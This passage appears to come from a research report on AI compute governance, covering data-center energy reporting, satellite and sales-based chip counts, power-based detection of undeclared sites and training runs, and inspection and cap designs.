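Maksimov compares the present with the 1973 oil embargo, when the US government relied on voluntary reports from energy companies and could not tell how serious the shortage was. Congress responded by creating new powers to collect data and, a few years later, the agency that became the EIA. Maksimov wants Congress to have the EIA require standard reports from data centers, with separate figures for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and for training and inference. Maksimov also proposes that federal regulators and NERC bring large loads under NERC's reliability standards, which would require developers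 to provide simulation data and consumption profiles.

The argument is mainly that grid operators who plan for too little demand risk blackouts, while planning for too much makes customers pay for power plants nobody needs. Maksimov also cites research estimates of the electricity behind one chatbot query, which range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. Some of that range reflects real differences between models and questions, so better reporting would narrow it but not remove it.

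The proposed split between training and inference would be the most valuable part for measuring AI, and the hardest to verify. A utility can check a site's total against its own meter, but not how the operator divided that total, and a cloud company may not know what its tenants are running. The same chips may train a model at night and run inference during the day. An agency would have to decide how to classify experiments and fine-tuning, then audit job records, before two companies' figures could be compared.

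Developers object to the burden. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF warning that the Texas audit could cost projects up to $15 billion. That is about $300 million for each of the 49.8 gigawatts, or 1% of the roughly $30 billion it costs to build a gigawatt of data center. Nearly all of it presumably comes from delay, since the paperwork itself wouldn't cost billions. The figure is therefore a reasonable argument against stopping construction while officials check paperwork, and a stronger one against any scheme that makes a grid connection conditional on AI rules. It is a poor argument against the EIA survey that Maksimov proposes, because an annual report from a site that is already running wouldn't delay anything.

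Companies also want secrecy, because a competitor who knew a site's monthly electricity use could work out how fast it was adding chips. Usually an agency sees all the data and publishes only totals, as in the EU. This protects the companies and is enough for grid planning. It works less well for AI policy, because outsiders would want to check a developer's declared capacity against its sites, and they can't do that with national totals.

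The security objection is strongest for the data NERC wants. Someone who knew the protection settings of every large data center in Virginia would know roughly what disturbance could disconnect them all from the grid at once. Publishing a site's yearly electricity use carries much less risk, since the largest sites are already visible from the air and their owners often announce their size in gigawatts.

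## Counting data centers and chips from satellites, permits and sales

Outsiders who can't see a utility's files can instead look for data centers one at a time, using satellite images and local permits, or use company accounts to work out how many chips manufacturers have sold. Epoch AI publishes one database of data centers and another of chip sales, and many other researchers build on them.

### Finding a site and estimating its power

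Researchers first look for data centers in news stories, company announcements, social media posts and other databases. These sources may name only a county. After *The New York Times* reported Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings and recognised them as Amazon's because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

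A warehouse can be as big as a data center, so the researchers also look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful because its capacity indicates how much heat the computers produce, and therefore how much power they use. The researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans.

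A count at Google's data center in Omaha found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry usually assumes that three gallons a minute carry away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so this flow would remove 212 MW.

Omaha is one of only two sites where the researchers could check the model against a known cooling capacity. At other sites, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of an estimate from another source, such as a chip count, but the researchers had tuned the model partly on those same sites. The model also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The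 model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

Permits fill some of these gaps. American data centers normally need an air permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size and sometimes includes blueprints. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers, where the generators may supply much less than the site's peak demand.

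### One site, building by building

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. The infrastructure company Crusoe built them, and Oracle owns the chips. Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and 103 MW of computing equipment, or about 127,000 H100-equivalents. The harder question is when each building started running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives this timeline:

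| Date | Buildings running | Computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Images show land clearing |
| Sept. 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement, images of a finished building |
| Dec. 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Completion date in a state filing, images |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Images, plus a month's allowance after a post by Oracle |
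| Sept. 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| Nov. 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Pace of the earlier buildings |

The September 2026 figure is strong because Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW. The November figure is much weaker because it relies on a comparison between two buildings. Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, so the researchers assumed it would also need seven more months. But their own timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, eight months after the September image, and the same interval would put Building 8 in late November. A quarter of the site's estimated capacity depends on this comparison.

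Judging progress from the outside had already misled Epoch AI once. On April 17, 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the capacity running at Abilene at 0.6 GW, including cooling, because four buildings appeared to be operating. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which implied that only two buildings were running, and Epoch AI halved its figure. In the March image, fewer cars were parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the two running buildings, suggesting that 3 and 4 were not yet operating.

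The power estimates are more consistent. Six sources put the total for each building, including cooling, at 139 to 190 MW. The researchers settled on 147 MW, or about 1.2 GW for all eight buildings.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting Nvidia's AI computing revenue among chip models, based on executives' comments to investors, and dividing each model's share by an estimated price. In the year to January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion. If 80% came from the H100 and the similar H200 at an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. At an average of $25,000, it would have sold about 3.3 million.

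Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave totals that can be used to check the model. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total was only 2% too low, but its Blackwell figure was 15% too low.

Other manufacturers' chips are harder to count. Google doesn't disclose how many of its own chips it makes, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design and supply them. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates, which can differ widely. It cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025 and one of 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It mostly follows SemiAnalysis because that firm's work is more detailed, and suggests that the government may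 have counted only chips made entirely within China.

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that installation takes three months, which leaves about 16 million in operation at that date.

Tech Jack Solutions, citing Epoch's June 2026 update, reports that world AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. The 2.6-fold annual growth mentioned earlier implies a doubling time of nearly nine months. Extrapolating these two rates through the end of 2026 gives a total of 52 to 66 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity for a single site has also doubled every seven months, but the record power has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt.

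### Why 12 GW of chips need 30 GW of data centers

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. The AI chips themselves accounted for about 40% of that, or 12 GW, so the gap between the two figures does not mean that most of the world's AI chips were missing from the sales count.

The difference comes from what each figure includes. The sales database counts only the chips' rated power, which totals 12 GW. Including the rest of the server and the network multiplies this by about 1.74, to 21 GW. Cooling and other facility overhead multiply it again by 1.2 to 1.4, for a total of 25 to 29 GW.

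If the 30 GW covers every chip sold, and a fifth of those chips had not yet been installed, the capacity in operation was closer to 24 GW.

### How much of the total researchers have located

When the site database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American data centers with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimated was roughly 15% of the world total. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and 44% of the total. On December 3, the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

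The 99 sites now in the database can draw 20.4 GW. If they hold 46% of the world's AI computing, and other sites get the same computing from each megawatt, the world total is about 44 GW. The 46% share is uncertain, and its range gives a world total between 26 and 68 GW, so the database is much more reliable for individual large sites than for the world as a whole.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) states that Epoch located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This appears to combine an outdated coverage share, from November 2025, with a later world total. The total is also in H100-equivalents, not chips. An inspector would count physical chips, and the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that the paper attributes to China could be about 450,000 Blackwells or 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

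Researchers can trace more of the total to an owner than to a building. Of the 20.2 million, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million (78%) as traced to a specific company. The rest consists of China's share and 3.36 million with "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner and could be in hidden facilities. The upper end may be too high, since the "other" group includes smaller companies that researchers can identify. Even chips with a known owner may be in places that nobody outside the company has found.

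The site and sales counts are not fully independent. When researchers don't know which chips a building contains, they infer them from sales and ownership data. They have also used site counts to estimate the total number of chips. In an earlier Epoch estimate, You and colleagues calculated that two Amazon sites held 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips, judged that this was about half of all those in use, and arrived at a total of 2.5 million. Epoch now relies mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed. When the two counts agree, it is still worth checking whether one was used to produce the other.

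### Stargate's announced and operating capacity

Stargate is a $500 billion data center project by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In September 2025, OpenAI announced five new sites with 7 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity over three years, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). By April 2026, Stargate had seven American sites and more than 9 GW planned. Epoch AI found that 0.3 GW was operating, about 3% of the plan.

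| Site | Planned, including cooling | What images showed by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Two buildings running, others under construction |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roofing on the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing on the first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations |
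| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land |

If all eight buildings at Abilene are now running, that site alone brings the share to about 12%. April's low figure wasn't a sign of failure, since most of the sites aren't due to be finished until late 2028.

Announced capacity figures also differ in what they include. The developer of the Shackelford County site advertises 1.4 GW, which covers only computing equipment, while the 2 GW in the table includes cooling for a Texas summer. The company behind a planned expansion can also change. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW site. A forecast based on OpenAI's plan would have given the right amount of construction in Abilene but attributed it to the wrong company.

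The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also found inconsistencies between satellite images and company statements for two data centers besides Stargate, one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Colossus in Memphis.

### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is harder to assess because researchers can see the buildings but have much less paperwork about their contents. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) first separated the likely AI buildings from the others. They excluded the northern zone because its three-storey buildings, though nearly the same as the rest, have far fewer cooling towers. The cooling equipment on four other buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment.

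They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes the buildings are about 76% full, the rate reported for the wider Horinger development area, which leaves 170 MW for the three that are running. No image shows which chips they contain, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom,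 making the estimate rough even for this database.

The estimate is still precise enough to compare Horinger with Colossus 2, the largest American site. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and the current figure of 1.475 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 lowers this to about 5.5%. Horinger is 14% as large when measured by the electrical power of its computing equipment. Huawei's chips deliver less computing per megawatt, so a comparison by electricity alone would make Horinger's computing capacity look two and a half times as large as it is.

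Chinese announcements suggest much larger sites. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reported in August that a campus belonging to the energy company Envision had begun operating in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with a "planned total capacity of 2 gigawatts". The article doesn't state how much of that capacity is running. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and named only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, neither of them under Envision's name.

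Even a complete list of sites in China would not show how much computing Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is two and a half times the figure in the ownership data, partly because it includes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent remotely. A site count could list rented machines abroad under another country and company.

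### Who uses the chips and for what

The same problem arises outside China, because contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. Knowing who owns the chips helps only when the owner is also the user. SpaceXAI owned most of the chips it used at the end of 2025, so Epoch AI could estimate its computing within a fairly narrow range, 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. The range for Meta's frontier AI lab was wider, 606,000 to 1.6 million, because outsiders don't know how Meta divides its large stock of chips between the lab and its other AI products.

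SpaceXAI has since become harder to measure too, because its parent company, SpaceX, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A new tenant doesn't need new cooling towers, so satellite images would show no change.

It is even harder to tell from images whether a site is training models or running them. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. This information came from people familiar with the plan. Satellites could help confirm the site's size once it is running, but the buildings would probably look the same from above if DeepSeek later used the chips for training.

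## Finding undeclared sites and undeclared training by their power use

Satellite images and sales records work best for finding data centers whose owners make little effort to hide them. A government enforcing a limit on AI would also have to look for undeclared sites and check declared sites for undeclared training. Monitoring electricity use could help with both, because chips can't run without electricity and training draws power in a different pattern from inference.

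### The smallest site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, for a data center that nobody is trying to hide. Below that size, its cooling equipment starts to look like the equipment on ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
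| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small stands out. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

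The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centers in satellite images. It identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. The 6 MW sites in Scher and Thiergart's example of a government that splits up its chips are in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure comes from one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

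A utility can easily see a 10 MW load, but the size of the load doesn't show what the customer is doing. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also use that much around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the EIA has identified 137 of those in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW. Power records are more useful when combined with satellite images, since a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much electricity as 8,000 homes is probably worth inspecting. Satellite images can be collected without permission, but power records require a cooperative utility, so they are much more useful to a government searching its own territory than to one watching a rival.

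### Sixteen chips on the electricity grid

Koopmanschap and Barten see nothing in the power records that would distinguish an AI site with 100 H100-equivalents from the millions of mid-size businesses in the United States. Parshall is more optimistic and considers sites with only 16 H100s, the largest group that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With their servers and cooling, the 16 chips would draw about 26 kW day and night, roughly the average use of 20 American households.

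Such a site is unlikely to be in an ordinary home, because it would use at least half the capacity of the small transformers that supply homes and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year.

Among businesses, steady loads are rarer than large loads. Utilities measure steadiness by the load factor, which is a customer's average demand divided by its peak demand. A shop that averages 30 kW and peaks at 60 kW has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of businesses that close at night. An AI site that runs constantly has a load factor close to 1.

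About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to check. The true number could be much higher, because the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings. The businesses that Koopmanschap and Barten worry about, such as cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, also run around the clock.

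The data for this test already largely exist. About 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters, which can record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour.

Utilities also have instruments on the feeders that carry electricity from a substation to its neighbourhood. Parshall tested whether such an instrument could detect a 26 kW load switching on, using readings from a substation at the California Institute of Technology that carried about 1 MW. During the day, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW, which could easily mask the new load. At night the load varied less, and a 26 kW jump was seven or eight times the usual fluctuation.

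False alarms would overwhelm a national search based on feeder readings. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, so one false alarm per feeder per day would add up to six million a month. The readings seem better suited to narrowing a search once investigators suspect a particular area.

### How many inspections a search would take

A small AI site could also share a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice if the AI site used a fifth or more of the business's electricity, so the business would need an average load at least five times the AI site's. About 235,000 American business sites are large enough. Electricity data can't narrow this list further, so inspectors would have to choose sites at random.

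Inspectors would need to find only one hidden site to expose the operation. Suppose a developer has 131 sites with 16 H100s each, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about two years. If inspectors visit 2.3% of the candidate sites in that time, each hidden site has a 97.7% chance of escaping a visit. The chance that all 131 escape is 0.977^131, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Visiting 2.3% of the candidates takes about 5,300 inspections, or 2,650 a year.

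In general, with *N* candidates and *S* hidden sites, the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance is:

*N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*S*))

A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to visit about a fifth of all the candidates, or 24,000 a year. The table gives the inspections needed per year for three sizes of training run and shows how they change under less favourable assumptions.

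| Operations | Hidden sites | Inspections a year | If half the visits to hidden sites fail | If inspectors don't know how big the sites are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 workplace inspections a year. Searching for a 10^26 training run would take about 9% as many inspections, while searching for a 10^25 run would need an agency of nearly the same size. The Spanish utility Endesa made far more visits, about 428,000 in 2024, to look for electricity theft and found 71,000 cases, although checking a meter is presumably quicker than searching a factory for a few servers.

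Training faster would not help the developer much. A run that takes half as long needs about twice as many sites, so inspectors need only half as many visits but have half the time to make them. The number of inspections needed per year stays about the same.

The calculation is more sensitive to the assumption that utilities notice any AI site that uses a fifth or more of a business's electricity. Parshall tested a simple rule that flagged any lasting rise of at least 20% in monthly consumption, and it missed 17–26% of such sites. Adding the missed sites back to the list nearly doubles the number of inspections. If half of the visits to hidden sites also failed, searching for a 10^26 run would take about 10,000 inspections a year, which still seems manageable, but searching for a 10^25 run would take more than 90,000.

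A 95% chance of detection would deter most companies, but perhaps not one that expected its model to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer who weighs the odds will cheat if the gain times the chance of escaping is larger than the penalty times the chance of being caught. At 95%, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty.

### How BC Hydro searched for stolen power

Utilities have looked for hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the province's main utility, BC Hydro. Parshall estimates from police records that there were around 4,000 sites, each drawing 20–40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling.

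BC Hydro installed smart meters and compared the electricity entering each feeder with the total that customers' meters recorded along it. Suppose 1,000 kW enters a feeder, the meters account for 940 kW and the wires lose 30 kW as heat. The remaining 30 kW is going somewhere without a meter, and a field crew can look for it. By December 2015, the company had 9,116 measuring points for this purpose, most of them on equipment it already owned. It reported that theft had fallen by more than 80%.

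This is good evidence that a utility can find thousands of small hidden loads, but weaker evidence that the feeder comparison works. Theft had been falling since 2012, and the feeder comparison began only in 2015, so the smart meters and the analysis of their data probably caused most of the decline.

The comparison also detects only electricity that nobody pays for. If an AI developer paid its bill, there would be no gap between the feeder and meter readings. BC Hydro also had a financial reason to look for unpaid use, but a utility has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time unless a regulator requires it.

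The public utility in Chelan County, Washington, is a closer precedent for finding customers who pay for their electricity. By March 2018, it had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency operations, and most of the miners it pursued were paying customers. It looked for them partly by watching for large, sustained increases in consumption.

### Spreading one training run over many sites

A search for small sites makes sense only if a developer could combine them to train one large model. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates at every step, which requires extremely fast connections. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before combining its results with those of the other sites, so the sites exchange far less data.

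Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulator to estimate the hardware cost of distributed training when every site is too small to require registration under the draft treaty. The estimates were $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed legal threshold this way, although the extra cost makes it unattractive today.

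Training this way would produce worse models for the same number of operations. Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and small sites lack the memory to train a model of the best size. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^26 operations on small sites would produce a model only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in an ordinary data center. The developer would break a law that counts operations while getting the benefit of only about a fifth of them.

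These estimates also go far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run of this type that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of 10^26. The simulator's results are more reliable near that size than at the top of the range.

Rahman estimates that a 10^26 run would need 4,706 sites. Parshall estimates 131, using a modified version of the same simulator and assuming faster internet connections and more memory. The lower number is the more cautious assumption for inspectors because fewer hidden sites are harder to find. With 4,706 hidden sites of similar size among 235,000 candidates, the formula above gives only about 75 inspections a year.

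Rahman finds that a training run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, would take only two sites. By the same formula, inspectors would need about 91,000 random visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. Random inspection therefore works best against large runs that few organisations could afford, and is close to useless against a run that costs $1.6 million.

Rahman considers sites this small undetectable by their heat or electricity use, but Parshall's results don't support so strong a claim. A site with its own meter would probably stand out, and detection is difficult mainly when a site shares a meter. Even if officials found a site, they might struggle to prove that it was part of a larger training run.

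For these reasons, Rahman puts more weight on chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers, limits on the computing power and memory of unregistered sites, and ordinary intelligence work. Chip tracking is especially useful because a training run spread across scattered sites is inefficient and needs more chips. Whistleblowers become more likely as the number of sites grows. Parshall estimates that 131 sites would need at least one or two full-time technicians, and electricians, internet providers and staff at each building might also notice the equipment.

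### Why training has a pulse

The pattern of a site's electricity use is more useful for recognising training than the amount. During training, thousands of chips work on one model in synchronised steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The chips then exchange their results, and none can start the next step until the exchange is finished.

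Chips use more power when calculating than when exchanging results. In published measurements, they spend 55–80% of each training step calculating, and their power drops by about 30% during the exchange. If the chips in a large cluster drew 100 MW while calculating, their draw would fall to about 70 MW roughly once a second, when they all exchange results.

Power use also fluctuates during inference, but without this regular rhythm. Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, and the software adds new requests as old ones finish.

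### Recognising training from a facility's meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) developed a program that looks for this beat in readings from a single meter outside the operator's control. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that continues from one piece to the next.

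The program has to allow for drift in that frequency, because one overheated chip or congested network link can slow every step. Physicists use the same technique to search for gravitational waves. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the pulse was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second.

On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Operators can hide some training from the meter, but in small-scale tests the hidden training needed about two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

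Billing records give only one total every 15 minutes, which is far too slow for this, even though the meters themselves sample the current thousands of times a second. Inspectors would probably have to install their own meter, but then they wouldn't need to trust the operator's equipment or staff.

### False alarms and missing data

The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a site running only inference would cause about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a version that accumulates evidence over time. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

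The program may be less accurate in real data centers, because it detects training by a regular rhythm in power use, and other activities can produce one too. Running a finished model over a large batch of documents, for example, may repeat the same steps at regular intervals. The power controls on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, also produced their own rhythm when the chip's workload varied. Inspectors could keep a list of known rhythms for each site, but they would need access to the hardware to compile it.

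A site with permission to train small models is harder to check, because its permitted runs also have a pulse, and the program can't identify which run a pulse comes from or measure how large that run is. The method therefore works better for checking a site that has declared only inference than for enforcing a rule that allows training up to some number of operations.

The greatest weakness is the lack of real data, because companies keep facility-level power measurements private. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they had to write their own model of inference and have not checked it against real recordings. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the inference model. Even a few weeks of readings from one large data center would be a much better test.

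Parshall used more realistic data, adding recordings of training jobs on 8 or 16 chips to readings from two research campuses in California. These jobs pulsed every 10 to 16 seconds, much more slowly than the large runs in the simulation, so a program designed for large sites could miss small ones. A job that was obvious at its own building's meter could disappear among other loads a few levels further up the grid.

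### Measuring at the chip

A sensor next to the chip gets a much clearer signal. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson trained the monitoring program only on recordings of permitted work, and it flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

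Kimpson also describes two earlier experiments that used labelled examples to teach programs to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy with a current probe, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip, using the chips' own sensors. Both experiments used real hardware, whereas the 96% from the facility meter came from a simulation.

Putting a probe on every chip would be difficult at a large site. If each chip at a site with 100,000 chips caused a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That figure is based on one false alarm, which is too few to establish a reliable rate, but the rate would clearly have to be very low. Inspectors would also need to install and protect a great many probes. It might be more practical to monitor the whole site with one meter and use probes on a sample of its chips.

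The chip-level method also depends on good recordings of permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That mistake is obvious, but other faults made the monitor miss training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors can catch some of these faults by running a known training job and checking that the monitor raises an alarm.

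Baker and colleagues include power meters and similar sensors among six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, but warn that the sensors still have unsolved technical problems. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology and could start much sooner, although it is hard to know how well they would work.

### Privacy and the legal limits on meter data

Electricity records can reveal when people are at home or when a factory adds a shift. Parshall notes that in the United States, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches are stricter for homes than for businesses. With an administrative warrant, officials there can also inspect a business under a regulatory programme without evidence of a crime. A search that is legal in one country may be illegal in another.

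Searching by electricity use risks flagging innocent people, as a dispute in Sacramento, California, shows. The municipal utility gave the police lists of addresses with high electricity use 90 times to help them find cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. According to court filings, the threshold for getting on a list fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. An average American household uses about 900 a month, so a large house with electric heating might have reached the lower threshold.

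A search for AI sites could avoid much of this problem. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 19,000 kilowatt-hours a month, almost seven times Sacramento's lower threshold, and are unlikely to be in a home. Lawmakers could therefore exclude residential meters and set the threshold in law, so that officials couldn't gradually lower it as they did in Sacramento.

Businesses would still have reason to object. Readings every 15 minutes can show a competitor when a factory is busy, and readings twice a second could reveal which machines it is running. Feeder readings are less intrusive because they combine many customers, about 1,300 on an average BC Hydro feeder, but this also makes a small site harder to find. A utility could also run the test itself and give officials only the accounts that fail it.

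Baker and colleagues would limit verification to operations that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Under that limit, inspectors could put a fast meter on a large AI data center without examining anyone else's electricity records. A search for sites with 16 chips would require the records of nearly a million commercial buildings, almost all of which have nothing to do with AI.

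## Setting a cap and enforcing it

Searching for undeclared data centers makes sense only if a rule limits what their owners may do. Most of the AI rules described so far are thresholds, which require developers to report or take precautions above a certain size, whereas a cap forbids anyone to exceed a given amount. Researchers have proposed caps on AI itself, and several governments already restrict data centers through their electricity supply, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI.

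### What to limit

A government could limit a site's peak power, its yearly energy use, the chips it contains or the operations it performs. A limit on peak power slows a developer down but sets no maximum size for a model. Under the assumptions used earlier for H100s, a site limited to 100 MW could perform 10^26 operations, about the amount used to train a recent frontier model, in 19 days. In a year, it could complete 19 such training runs or a single run of nearly 2 × 10^27 operations.

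A limit on yearly energy comes closer to capping the size of a training run. The same run of 10^26 operations uses about 46 gigawatt-hours, so a company with that yearly allowance could do it once a year, whether it drew 100 MW for 19 days or 50 MW for 38. It would have to wait for the next year's allowance to train anything larger.

A limit on chips works much like a limit on peak power, because a developer can compensate by running the chips for longer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) compares this kind of cap with a budget of operations that resets at regular intervals. It uses a catalogue of past innovations, and the computing each one needed, to estimate how much either cap would slow the invention of better training methods. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of those innovations, as would a cap equal to the operations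 used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The real effect could be smaller, since researchers under a cap would try to use less computing. A limit on computing could therefore stop very large training runs while the methods for smaller ones kept improving.

### Whose use to count

A limit per site is the easiest to enforce, but a developer can link several sites for one training run, so the rules could limit the links too. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. The equipment requires only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need physical access to check it.

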